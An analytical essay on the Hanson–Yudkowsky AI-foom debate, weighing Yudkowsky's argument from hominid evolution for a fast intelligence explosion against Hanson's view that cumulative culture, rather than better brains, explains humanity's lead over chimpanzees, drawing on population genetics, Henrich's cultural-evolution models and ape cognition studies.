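# Culture or Brains: Hanson's Objection to Yudkowsky's Argument from Human Evolution

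## What Yudkowsky infers from human evolution

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which a machine that is good at designing machines builds a smarter successor, which builds a still smarter one, until the result far exceeds human ability. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about how fast such a process would run. They debated it again in person in 2011, and Yudkowsky's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). The book also contains *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a technical paper in which Yudkowsky restated the case for a fast explosion. Much of that case rests on the evolution of human ancestors.

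The paper is about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further a mind improves by using its abilities to improve itself. An AI that finds a better algorithm for its own reasoning can use it to look for the next one. How far this process goes depends on whether the gains continue or shrink.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with a nuclear pile, where k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Its pace depends on k and the delay before each new round of neutrons. The first pile, in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled only every two minutes because the reaction depended on a small fraction of neutrons that emerge late. With the same k and no late neutrons, its output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

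For minds, a k below 1 means self-improvement dies out. A k slightly above 1 gives something like a faster version of the world economy's growth, which is roughly the view Yudkowsky attributes to Hanson. A k well above 1, with little delay between rounds, gives a hard takeoff, or "foom", in which AI improves itself very fast from modest to far superhuman ability. Yudkowsky expects a local takeoff, inside one project, while Hanson expects a global one, shared across many projects and the economy.

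### The hominid argument

In this debate, "hominids" means the human line since it split from the chimpanzee line. Yudkowsky infers from hominid evolution that improving artificial minds would bring large returns. His argument has four premises.

1. Natural selection worked in much the same way throughout. It had no foresight, and nothing as basic as the invention of sex changed how it operated during the period.
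2. Successive gains in hominid cognition did not take ever more selection.
3. Engineers should find the path to better minds no harder than blind selection did.
4. An AI can feed its gains back into itself. Hominids could not redesign their own brains.

Yudkowsky concludes that if evolution, a blind and steady process, kept getting substantial gains from improving brains, then a mind that improves itself should see its progress speed up sharply once it can make significant improvements.

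Yudkowsky says that intelligence grew with cumulative selection along a "linear or moderately superlinear" curve. Returns are linear when each added unit of selection yields as much intelligence as the one before, superlinear when it yields more, and diminishing when it yields less. The claim he defends hardest is that the record shows no sign of diminishing returns.

His first piece of evidence is the spacing of the fossils. About 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from *Homo sapiens*. If each improvement had taken ten times as long as the last, the later stretch should have been far longer than the earlier one. Yudkowsky himself notes the objection that these are just named fossils, and that nobody has measured how much cognition improved between them. He answers by pointing to brain sizes, throat shapes, preserved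 tools and campfires, which seem to him to show linear progress or a little better. He admits that this is hand-waving, and he is judging by eye several things that nobody can put on one scale.

Dated fossils show improvement per million years, while the claim concerns improvement per unit of selection. The first can rise without the second if selection pressure increased, that is, if differences in brains came to have a stronger effect on the number of surviving offspring. Yudkowsky thinks this almost certainly happened, since competition between humans depends on brains far more than competition between scorpions does. If selection on brains doubled in strength halfway through, strictly linear returns would appear on a chart against time as a line that becomes twice as steep in the middle. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the upward bend in hominid brain size therefore does not establish superlinear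 returns.

But if selection on brains became a thousand times stronger, even steeply diminishing returns might look like steady progress over time, which would threaten the argument. Yudkowsky replies that if later steps were much harder than earlier ones, other animals should have been catching up. Chimpanzees should have reached protolanguage (strings of words with little grammar) in the long time hominids took to get from there to full syntax. Instead, humans have the cognitive niche to themselves, while none of the millions of poisonous species has come to dominate the "poison niche". This is suggestive, but anything that compounds within a single species could produce such a lead, and the paper considers a cultural explanation.

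### The inference from brain size

Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference between the two species is "almost certainly algorithmic", a matter of how the brain processes information. Strong selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain fourfold were enough to make a human, humans should have evolved much sooner. He therefore doesn't treat the difference in size as a measure of how much intelligence a given amount of extra brain adds.

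Yudkowsky's argument from brain size is about how evolution divides a body's limited energy between the brain and other uses, such as the immune system. In a species near equilibrium, one more unit of energy should add about the same number of offspring wherever it goes. If it added more offspring when spent on the immune system, selection would favour individuals with smaller brains and stronger immune systems. This is a claim about marginal returns, the gain from one more unit of an input with everything else held fixed.

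The human brain uses roughly 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation improved the brain's algorithms so that the same thinking needed only 19%, the brain might shrink and leave more energy for the rest of the body. That should happen if extra thinking no longer helped an animal to leave offspring, or if extra neurons added hardly any extra thinking. Hominid brains grew instead, so Yudkowsky argues that extra thinking must have kept helping hominids to leave more offspring, and that extra brain must have kept producing extra thinking. This growth fits a pattern economists call the Jevons paradox, in which a more efficient way of using a resource leads people to use more of it in total.

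When Yudkowsky announced the paper online, he gave this argument as an example of its new ideas, but cautioned that the growth of the brain is evidence of rising marginal returns in fitness and does not directly show how intelligence scales with brain size. It also gives no figure for the returns. It does count against the sceptical view that steady gains in AI ability require exponentially more hardware, since hominids went from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* without anything like a hundredfold increase in brain size.

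The step from bigger brains to better algorithms seems less secure than the rest. A richer food supply, or any change in hominid life that made thinking more useful, would also have allowed larger brains without better algorithms. The trend toward larger brains also seems to have stopped. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, and some people have unusually large heads even though their mothers survived the birth, so the birth canal does not look like a hard limit. Yudkowsky infers that there has been no strong selection for larger brains as such in very recent evolution. He allows that the fitness returns on thinking may have levelled off sharply by then, which would mean diminishing returns in offspring but not necessarily in cognition.

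### How small each improvement can have been

The remaining defence against a hidden fall in returns comes from population genetics. Take a mutation whose carriers leave on average 1 + s times as many offspring as everyone else, in a population of N individuals. When s is small,

- the chance that a single new copy spreads to the whole population is about 2s;
- if it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations.

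Park, Simon and Krug (2009) derive both in *The speed of evolution in large asexual populations*. A new mutation starts in one individual, and its survival depends on chance for the first few generations, since even a carrier with an advantage may leave no offspring. If the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1 + s, the probability π that the line survives satisfies π = 1 − e^(−(1+s)π), and for small s the solution is close to 2s. Chance matters much less once there are about 1/(2s) carriers. The time the mutation takes to spread is derived from the ratio of carriers to non-carriers, which grows by a factor of 1 + s in each generation. The ratio must rise from about 1/N to about N, a factor of N², which takes 2 ln(N)/ln(1 + s) generations, or roughly 2 ln(N)/s.

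Yudkowsky considers a mutation with a 3% advantage (s = 0.03) in a population of 500,000. It has a 6% chance of spreading through the population. The natural logarithm of 500,000 is about 13.1, so spreading would take 2 × 13.1 / 0.03, or about 875 generations. A 3% advantage is a generous figure. For a 1% advantage in a population of a million, Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* gives 2,763 generations.

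The estimate of 2s for the chance of spreading holds up well in simulation. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* simulated a single advantageous mutant in a population of 250,000, with 200,000 runs for each value of s. The results followed 2s closely at small values of s and fell below it at larger ones. The estimate of how long spreading takes is rougher. Bisschop, Lohse and Setter (2021), in *Sweeps in time*, use 2 ln(2Ns)/s for organisms with two copies of each gene, where N is the effective population size and s is the advantage from carrying one copy. With the same inputs, this formula gives about 690 generations, so 875 is best read as "several hundred".

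Both formulas imply that a mutation with a smaller advantage is less likely to spread and takes longer to do so. If s falls tenfold, to 0.3%, the mutation has a 0.6% chance of spreading and needs nearly 9,000 generations. If s falls a thousandfold, the chance is 0.006% and the time is about 875,000 generations. By Yudkowsky's count, only a few hundred thousand generations separate humans from chimpanzees, so mutations that weak would have contributed almost nothing. Since hominid brains did keep changing, the typical successful mutation must have kept a sizable advantage. Yudkowsky applies this to a report that human genetic change has sped up a hundredfold since farming began. Even if the report is right, he argues, the return on each mutation cannot have fallen steeply. Heavier selection on brains would instead suggest that a great deal of selection, with linear returns, produced a very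 large mental gap between humans and chimpanzees.

The limit applies to fitness, however, which is irrelevant to an AI. If hominids competed for mates who seemed even slightly cleverer than the rest, a tiny gain in cognition could have brought a large gain in offspring. Yudkowsky agrees, and says that to the extent this happened, we should lower our estimate of what carries over to machines, because a machine working on a scientific problem gets no disproportionate reward for being slightly better than its rivals.

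The formulas also don't determine how often useful mutations arise. In the simplest case, where beneficial mutations are too rare to overlap, Park, Simon and Krug find that the speed of adaptation is proportional to s²NU, where U is the rate at which beneficial mutations arise. If improvements became harder to find but each was worth as much as before, U would have fallen and progress would have slowed, other things being equal. Here too, judging whether progress slowed depends on fossils and on guesses about how selection pressure changed.

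### From natural selection to self-improvement

Even a reliable curve for natural selection would be of limited interest if engineers faced a different one. Yudkowsky argues that the engineers' curve should be lower, meaning that each stretch of the path is easier for them. Natural selection can only reach a design through intermediate forms that are useful in themselves. This is why freely rotating wheels have evolved only a handful of times despite being very efficient, while an engineer can picture the whole wheel and then build it. Selection's head start of hundreds of millions of years matters less given that a 3% improvement takes 875 generations to spread.

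Engineers could be faster than evolution at every stage and still spend a different share of their time on each. Yudkowsky's own example is a world in which engineers take eighty years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*. Both stages are vastly quicker than they were for evolution, but the second, which was short for evolution, is the longer one for engineers. He says he would be astonished to see this. Humans and chimpanzees share most of their neural architecture, so human intelligence looks like a small addition to what was already there, and it would be odd for engineers to build the larger part and then struggle with the addition. That is a reasonable bet about how difficulty for evolution relates to difficulty for engineers, but it is less certain than the claim that engineering is easier overall, and the argument for a fast takeoff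 depends on it.

In the last step, the mind takes over from selection the work of improving itself, which Yudkowsky calls folding the curve in on itself. Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Hard Takeoff* compares this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. If the holder spends the interest, the total received grows linearly, as y = mt, where m is the rate of return and t is time. Reinvesting it makes growth proportional to the amount already there, dy/dt = my, so the amount grows exponentially, as e^(mt). Similarly, selection pushed hominid brains along the curve from outside at a roughly steady rate, whereas a self-improving AI moves along it at a speed set by its current ability.

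How fast a mind's ability grows depends on the returns to work on improving it. Let x be the total work done so far, and suppose the mind's ability y sets the rate of further work, so that dx/dt = y. If returns are linear, ability grows exponentially. If ability rises only with the square root of x, a fairly mild case of diminishing returns, it grows linearly over time. If ability rises with the square of x, it reaches infinity in a finite time. No physical system would do that, but the result suggests faster-than-exponential growth. Yudkowsky therefore needs only linear returns, not superlinear ones, for runaway growth.

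A commenter on the 2008 post pointed out that m can take any value, so the equation doesn't distinguish slow growth from fast. Yudkowsky answers that moderate speeds are unlikely. He expects a self-improving mind to get stuck if its improvements are trivial compared with those of long-run selection, and to improve faster and faster if it gets past that point, with only a narrow range in between. He also expects an AI to have means of growth that hominids lacked. By the post's estimate, hominid brains grew about fivefold in five million years, while a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. He gives no value for m and says he sticks to qualitative predictions.

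All of this treats the hominid record as a record of what better individual brains can do, and Hanson disputes that reading.

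## What Hanson claims about culture, and when he said it

Hanson's culture objection is that cumulative culture explains the human lead over chimpanzees more than better individual brains do. Cumulative culture is the knowledge and skills that people pass on and improve over generations until no individual could invent them alone. Hanson was making this objection by 2011, two years before Yudkowsky's paper, so he was then answering an earlier form of Yudkowsky's argument. The book he later cited in support, by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, was published in 2015.

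### The 2011 debate

In late June 2011, the two men debated at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of the world than the first farmers or industrialists did. In the transcript in their book, Yudkowsky uses chimpanzees as evidence that a small change in a mind's architecture can matter enormously. Human and chimpanzee brains have almost the same areas, and five million years was too short for evolution to build much complex new machinery. Yet chimpanzees do no science and play almost no part in the economy.

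Hanson first put this down to temperament. He said chimpanzees could do many jobs in human society if they were willing to take orders, and that it wasn't clear their cognitive abilities were "really that lagging". Humans have domesticated only a small fraction of animal species, and those aren't the cleverest. Temperament might explain why chimpanzees don't work in laboratories, but it doesn't explain how humans came to build them, and for that Hanson turned to culture. Humans developed the ability to transmit culture, which he called "the obvious explanation" for their faster growth, and language let them accumulate insights socially rather than in their genes.

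Yudkowsky answered with the example of Kanzi, an ape who picked up human skills as an infant by watching researchers teach his mother, but never went on to do science. Kanzi was willing to learn, so his case counts against the explanation from temperament. It counts less against the explanation from culture, because apes may fall just short of being able to build on what they learn.

Hanson allowed that some change in brain architecture may have made culture possible. He doubted that many more such changes remained for AI researchers to find, and Yudkowsky replied that one or two might be enough. Hanson also imagined giving a group of humans better brain architecture and leaving them isolated in a forest. He argued that the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because of everything it has built up since language began.

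A few days later, on 3 July, Hanson set out the objection more carefully in *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011). He wrote that chimpanzees have some culture, but not enough. Language made human culture more precise and easier to pass on, and humans had more use for culture because their hands were free and they ranged more widely. He added that culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support, and concluded that "no big architectural advantages are needed to explain human domination".

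### From 2013 to 2026

Hanson returned to the subject twice in early 2013, before Yudkowsky's paper came out. In *A History Of Foom* (2013), he looked for the causes of the three sudden, lasting rises in growth he recognises, which came with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Many things changed at about the same time in each case, so it is hard to pick out the change that made the others possible. For humans he chose culture, meaning a strong ability to copy other people's behaviour reliably. He thought a capacity for ritual was clearly key to this, while language, cooking and wide travel helped but may not have been essential. For farming he chose long-range trade routes, and for industry, networks of specialists. He concluded that growth had sped up mainly when people found better ways to share innovations.

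In a February post that also appears in the debate book, he called these cases a "useful, if weak" guide to future jumps in growth. He argued that dozens of factors that affect growth have come and gone over the last few million years, but growth rates have risen suddenly and lastingly only three times. One more factor, such as AIs that can redesign their own minds, is therefore unlikely to cause another jump unless there is a special reason to expect one. Three cases is a small sample, however, and Yudkowsky would choose different ones. He compares AI with the origin of natural selection and the arrival of humans, and leaves out farming and industry.

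Yudkowsky's paper followed that spring. On 1 May, in *Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a blogger accused him of ignoring cultural evolution in his discussion of Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. Yudkowsky considers a deliberately naive forecast in which human researchers of constant speed double the speed of computers every 18 months. If the researchers themselves ran on those computers, the next doubling would take 9 months and the one after it 4.5, and speeds would reach infinity after 36 months. The blogger objected that human researchers have not been constant. Their genes may have stayed the same over the last century, but their culture, machines and software kept improving. If so, some of the past progress came from better-equipped researchers, and the forecast exaggerates what a given amount of research achieves. This is a reasonable point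 about Moore's law, but Hanson had raised culture two years earlier and applied it directly to human evolution.

Henrich's book, *The Secret of Our Success*, appeared in 2015. Hanson reviewed it that December in *How Plastic Are Values?* (2015) and wrote that he felt he had learned more from it than from the last dozen books he had read. He drew a lesson from it about happiness and did not mention AI. Henrich describes how children come to enjoy the burn of chili peppers because they want to be like people they admire. Hanson inferred that future people could learn to like many conditions that would seem unpleasant today.

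He made that connection in April 2016, in a conversation with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that was investigating the risks of advanced AI. *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016) is Open Philanthropy's summary, so the wording isn't Hanson's. It attributes to Henrich the claim that culture, rather than simply the small genetic differences between humans and other primates, was the main reason humans became dominant, and that they advanced much faster once their ability to store knowledge in culture passed a threshold. Hanson then suggested that a large community of AIs might gain from something similar.

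Hanson's strongest wording comes from *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview with the research group AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI. He said he was deferring to the research on human uniqueness, which he took to be broadly in agreement. He said that a chimpanzee's mental capacities aren't that different from a human's overall, and that an individual human without the advantage of cultural evolution "isn't really much better".

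He also explained how small changes could have been enough. People acquire culture mainly by watching someone nearby and copying what they do. This takes good observation, the ability to map another person's movements onto one's own, and fine control of the body. Speech takes a mouth that can make more distinct sounds. Hanson thinks modest improvements like these took humans past the threshold, while chimpanzees stayed just below it.

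Hanson was still writing about culture in autumn 2026, but posts such as *Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift* and *Moralized Trends Are Often Extended* are about how values change, not about human origins.

### The objection as an argument

Hanson's statements amount to the following argument.

1. Modest changes in brain and body carried human ancestors over a threshold, after which they could share and accumulate knowledge.
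2. Most of the later growth in human power came from that accumulation.
3. The human lead over chimpanzees is therefore not an example of one design change making a single mind vastly more capable.

Hanson's own figures show how much growth the second step could account for. In another blog post, *The Growth Groove Game*, he estimates that from about two million years ago, the number of human-like hunter-gatherers doubled every quarter of a million years. From about ten thousand years ago, the number of farmers doubled every thousand years. For the last two hundred years, world output has doubled about every fifteen years. That comes to roughly 8 doublings before farming, 10 under farming and 13 under industry. About 23 of the 31 doublings therefore happened in the last ten thousand years, after the trend toward larger brains had apparently stopped. The figures measure people and output rather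 than intelligence, and the hominid argument is mostly about the period of the first 8 doublings. Still, they suggest that today's gap in power between humans and chimpanzees is a very poor measure of the gap between their brains.

Hanson also argued in 2011 that whatever first set humans apart caused no immediate jump in the population they could support, and only made that population grow faster. He inferred that any improvement in brain architecture must have helped mainly by spreading innovations. This seems to me weak evidence against better brains, since brains that improved gradually would also have raised the population gradually.

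The objection concerns the second premise of the hominid argument, that successive gains in cognition did not take ever more selection. Testing that premise requires some idea of how large the gains were. To judge their size, Yudkowsky relies partly on preserved tools and campfires, and on the human monopoly of the cognitive niche. If Hanson is right, tools improved partly because each generation started with more knowledge, and a slight advantage in learning from others could have produced the monopoly. The size of the human lead then doesn't measure the returns to better brains, though those returns might still have been linear or better.

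The objection doesn't directly affect the inference from brain size, because that inference rests on the growth of the brain itself, not on how much humans achieved with it. Hanson guesses in *The Growth Groove Game* that cultural change "probably required big enough brains". Culture may be part of the reason extra thinking kept helping hominids leave offspring, but the extra thinking still helped.

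### How much smarter individual humans are

In a strong version of the objection, individual humans are hardly smarter than apes. In a moderate version, they are smarter, but culture accounts for most of humans' advantage over apes.

Hanson's most explicit words, from 2019, support the strong version, and so does his 2011 remark about chimpanzees' cognitive abilities. But in 2019 he also granted that there is "some difference", since chimpanzees still seem to lack something they need for culture even when people try to teach them, and he described humans as somewhat better at certain mental tools. *The Growth Groove Game* fits the moderate version, since Hanson guesses in it that hunter-gatherers kept growing in number because new mental features made it easier to pass on behaviour.

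In 2019 he was also comparing chimpanzees with a human who has had no benefit from culture. The strong version is therefore compatible with someone who grows up with language, numbers and other people's ideas thinking far better than any chimpanzee, even if the brain they were born with is only slightly better.

If the strong version is true, the hominid argument relies on a gain in individual ability that hardly occurred. Evidence that humans reason much better than apes with little help from culture would refute the strong version. Hanson needs only the moderate version, under which the size of the human lead is not a measure of the quality of human brains. The moderate version allows for real gains in individual ability, which may or may not have shown diminishing returns.

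### What would change Hanson's mind

When AI Impacts asked Hanson what evidence could change his view, he mentioned a big architectural difference between human and other primate brains, or some more fundamental new capability. He gave the example of abstraction. He said that all brains are organised partly by how abstract or concrete things are, but humans seem able to talk about abstractions in ways that other animals can't, and an extra piece of architecture might be responsible. However, his reading suggested that human brains mostly put a different emphasis on the same parts.

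He then added that "even small parts can be potent". A program with 100,000 lines of code may spend 90% of its time on 100 of them. Because the brain works in parallel, Hanson reasoned, the equivalent of those 100 lines would fill 90% of its volume. The remaining code would take up little space, but the brain wouldn't work without it. Hanson used this to argue that brains are hard to understand, but it also weakens his own case, because human and chimpanzee brains could look nearly identical and still differ in some small structure that matters a great deal.

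Another objection, from a commenter on the interview, is that the outcomes for the two species differ enormously even if their brains differ only slightly. A laboratory that improves its AI in small steps might likewise cross an important threshold without noticing. Nothing in Hanson's account of human evolution rules this out. He denies that one design change made a single mind vastly more capable, but he does hold that modest changes transformed the world.

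### The separate argument about specialised tools

Hanson's main reason for doubting a hard takeoff is his view that intelligence consists of many specialised tools with no powerful general method behind them, rather than his claims about culture. In the 2016 conversation with Open Philanthropy, he argued that the brain contains many modules with different structures and may use several for a single task, so improving any one module raises overall performance only a little. In 2019 he compared intelligence with industry and education, where many specific tools provide most of the value and the most general ones provide relatively little.

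Either argument could be right without the other. Intelligence might rest on a few simple principles that apes and humans share, while culture explains why humans achieved so much more. Or intelligence might consist of thousands of tools, most of which work better in humans, with culture adding little. Hanson told AI Impacts that researchers could test how much architecture matters by building AI systems with different architectures, varying the effort they put into each, and comparing the results. If a better architecture improved performance by a factor of 100 rather than by 10%, that would count heavily against his view of intelligence, but it wouldn't settle why humans achieved more than chimpanzees.

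## Whether culture or better brains explain the human lead

Hanson's claim about human origins depends on research that Henrich has done much to shape. In *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, Henrich (2023) argues that human ancestors began to accumulate culture well over a million years ago. He thinks a change in their environment triggered this, and that no new gene had to come first. Hanson more cautiously assumes that modest changes in brain and body came first.

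Henrich also argues that copying can be useful even when nobody knows why a skill works. Traditional maize recipes in the Americas call for wood ash, which releases niacin that would otherwise be unavailable and so prevents pellagra, a serious deficiency disease. When researchers asked about the ash, people said it was just their custom. A cook who trusted her own reasoning and left out the ash would have put her family at risk of pellagra.

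Henrich's example of people without the right culture is an American expedition of 1854. Lieutenant Isaac Strain led a party of 27 into the forest of Darien, in Panama, to look for a canal route, and ignored the advice of the local Cuna people. When the men's fishhook broke, they could not make the hooks, spears or canoes that the Cuna used. They poisoned themselves with plants and a toad, and survived mostly on palm nuts, whose acid damaged their teeth. Six had died by the time a British survey team arrived with Cuna canoes and guides. The Cuna had prospered in the area for centuries or longer, as had monkeys, whose brains are far smaller than those of humans.

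This is good evidence that capable adults cannot quickly invent a foraging way of life. It is weaker evidence about brains, partly because Strain's men may have been held back by their digestion as well as their lack of knowledge. Henrich thinks cooking left humans with small stomachs, short colons and weak jaws. He is also sure that humans would lose a survival contest even against monkeys new to that forest, but this is a guess.

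### Group size and lost skills

Henrich also holds that larger and better-connected groups can sustain more complex skills. In his 2004 model of this, learners in each generation try to copy the most skilled person they can find. A typical copy falls short of the original by an amount α. Copies vary, however, with a spread β, and the best copy in a large group is likely to be better than the best in a small one. With N learners, the average level of skill, z, changes in each generation by

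Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill therefore grows only if N is larger than e^(α/β − 0.577). As an invented example, if α is 6 times β, the group needs about 226 learners to keep the skill from decaying. If a harder skill raises the ratio to 8, the group needs about 1,670.

Better brains matter in this model too, because someone who copies more accurately has a smaller α. In a group of 1,000, with β set at 1, lowering α from 8 to 7 turns a loss of about 0.5 units of skill per generation into a gain of about 0.5. A modest improvement in learning can therefore decide whether a group accumulates culture at all, as Hanson suggests. But even after the group crosses that threshold, each further unit taken off α adds another unit of skill per generation.

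Henrich built the model to explain what happened in Tasmania. He argued that after rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia, the smaller pool of learners gradually lost some of its more complex tools. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject this explanation. They object that the effect of population size disappears if people copy only their parents, a random person or the majority. They also cite studies that found no significant link between population size and the complexity of tools.

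Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the original model already allowed for copying parents. If people copy the most skilled person only some of the time and their parents otherwise, change is slower but the threshold stays the same. They add that the important number is how many people share knowledge, which a census doesn't measure. *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* partly supports this second point. In its simulations, the correlation between population size and cultural complexity was 0.27 when distant groups rarely adopted each other's practices and 0.47 when they often did.

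Two of the critics had earlier published results that favoured Henrich. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, found that the Tasmanian model largely held up under more conservative assumptions. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, compared 40 farming and herding peoples and found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits.

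*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* describes an experiment with paper planes that provides evidence against Hanson. Planes flew further over successive generations when each person learned from one predecessor, but not when they learned from two or four. The extra examples may have overloaded people's working memory. If so, a larger group helps only those who can make use of it, which is another way for better brains to matter. The paper also cites an archaeological review that found Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but kept making more complex things, such as clothes and canoes.

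Henrich and colleagues say that little depends on Tasmania, and I think that is true for Hanson's objection. It requires that humans accumulated culture, but not that population size determined how fast they did so.

### Inventing and absorbing

Heyes (2020) writes in *Culture* that social learning is ubiquitous among animals and often gives a group its own typical behaviour, but more rarely leads to improvement over generations. Intelligence without such improvement doesn't seem to bring much power. The forum discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* opens by observing that chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than lions and leopards, yet they don't dominate these cats, which sometimes kill them.

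One participant in that discussion takes an extreme version of the culture objection, writing that humans differ from chimpanzees purely in how reliably they imitate, and that the two species have "virtually the same" individual intelligence. Testing this means separating the ability to work things out alone from the ability to learn what others have worked out, which is hard in practice. Even an engineer who invents a machine by herself uses numbers, concepts and methods that other people taught her.

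Ramsey and Meneganzin's *Multilevel Innovativeness and Cross-Species Comparisons* describes innovativeness as something an individual or a group can have. A society may produce more inventions because its members are more inventive or because more of them are exchanging ideas, which makes it harder still to tell whether culture or better brains explain the human lead.

### Young children and apes

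The most useful direct comparison comes from Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The chimpanzees came from two African sanctuaries and were ten years old on average. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or judging which of two quantities was larger. The other six were social, such as following a person's gaze or solving a problem after watching someone else solve it.

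| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration (one of the social tasks) | 86% | 10% | 7% |

Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans have evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with others, and are not simply more intelligent across the board. This is close to what Hanson needs to support his objection. If the difference were general intelligence, the children should have done better on both kinds of task.

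The tie on physical tasks depends on one of the four tests of causal understanding, in which 74% of the chimpanzees but only 23% of the children managed to pull in a reward with a stick. This test consisted of a single trial, yet it counted as much towards the average as a test with 15 trials. Without it, the physical scores would be about 73% for the children and 67% for the chimpanzees. The children did better on the other three tests of causal understanding. When a noise gave away where a reward was hidden, for example, they chose correctly 85% of the time and the chimpanzees 61%. On social tasks, the children would still lead if learning from a demonstration were left out, though by about 20 percentage points instead of 38.

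Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the causal tests leave room for another explanation. Humans may be better at understanding causes they can't see, including other people's thoughts. The human advantage would then be a more general ability to reason, which showed up most clearly in the social tasks. They still find it plausible that this ability first evolved for understanding other people.

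It is also unclear how well these tests detect differences in ability. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave them to 18 macaques and baboons, whose results were largely comparable to those of apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. If the tests hardly distinguish monkeys from apes, equal scores for children and apes are weak evidence that their brains are equally capable.

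Toddlers are useful for this comparison because they haven't yet learned to read or gone to school. But these children had been using language for about a year, so culture had already begun to shape their thinking. Their brains also had years of growth ahead, while many of the chimpanzees were well past infancy. The study shows that, from an early age, humans are far better than apes at learning from others, but it can't show how well an adult human would reason without culture. Adults far surpass apes on physical problems, and that could come from a maturing brain, years of instruction or both.

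The forum participant says that children who grew up without human company behave no more intelligently than chimpanzees. Their behavior doesn't show the effect of losing culture alone, because they also went without the care that a human child needs to develop. A fair comparison would be with a chimpanzee raised in similar isolation.

People who think individual humans are hardly smarter than apes sometimes point to a young chimpanzee named Ayumu. In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007), Inoue and Matsuzawa taught chimpanzees the order of the numerals 1 to 9. They then flashed five numerals on a touchscreen and covered them with white squares, which the chimpanzee had to touch in the order of the numerals they hid. When the numerals appeared for only 210 milliseconds, too short a time to search the screen by moving the eyes, Ayumu was right about 79% of the time. None of the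 nine university students tested came close, but Ayumu's mother did worse than the average student.

Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, noticed that Ayumu had practised for many sessions, while the students hadn't practised at all. When they let two people practise, both became as accurate as Ayumu. In a later study, which used a memory task that didn't require extensive training, chimpanzees performed about as well as seven-year-old children, according to the University of St Andrews' *New study on chimpanzee working memory*. These results don't show that apes have better memories than adult humans.

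### Similar brains, opposite conclusions

Human brains look like enlarged chimpanzee brains. Hanson takes the resemblance as a sign that evolution made no major redesign, so most of the human lead must have come from something else. Yudkowsky takes it as a sign that evolution produced enormous gains by changing very little. Both would expect the two brains to look alike, so the resemblance doesn't favour either view. They disagree about how much a human brain can do, which anatomy doesn't measure.

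The human lead could have come from larger brains, better algorithms, culture or some mixture of these. Yudkowsky argues for algorithms on the grounds that size alone would have produced humans much sooner. This assumes that hominids could have fed a larger brain. If food was the limit, brains could have grown only as fast as the food supply improved, and the delay would not be evidence of new algorithms. Culture may have eased that limit, since cooking and better hunting would have provided more usable energy, so larger brains might be partly a product of culture. Algorithms are the hardest of the three to assess because they don't fossilise, and their share has to be inferred from what size and culture don't explain.

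### Dividing the credit

An invented example shows why it is hard to say how much of the human lead is due to culture and how much to better brains. Suppose the following numbers measure what a species can achieve.

| | Without culture | With culture |
|---|---|---|
| Ape brain | 1 | 1 |
| Human brain | 3 | 3,000 |

The total gain, from 1 to 3,000, is 2,999. If the brain improves first, it adds 2, and culture then adds 2,997. If culture comes first, it adds nothing, because an ape brain can't use it, and the better brain then adds all 2,999. Averaged over the two orders, each accounts for about half the gain. Hanson and Yudkowsky could agree on every number in the table and still each attribute nearly all of the gain to the cause he prefers.

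These numbers also don't show how much a still better brain would add. With culture in place, a brain 10% better than a human one might raise the total from 3,000 to 3,300, or to 30,000, and either result would be consistent with the table. This marginal return to a better brain matters more to the hominid argument than the division of credit does. Yudkowsky can't infer it from the 3,000, since an unknown part of that comes from culture, and Hanson can't infer that it is small from the fact that a human brain achieves only 3 without culture.

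### Whether culture made better brains pay

Brains and culture evolved together, rather than one after the other as in the example. In Henrich's theory of gene-culture coevolution, culture changes which genes selection favours, and those genes in turn support more culture. He attributes the rapid growth of human brains over the last two million years to the need to acquire, store, organise and pass on a growing body of knowledge.

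Someone who accepts the hominid argument can use this point to support it. If culture made bigger brains worth having, then bigger brains had returns, and Yudkowsky's inference from brain size still holds. But as culture grew, it would also have strengthened the selection pressure on brains, and that increase can hide diminishing returns.

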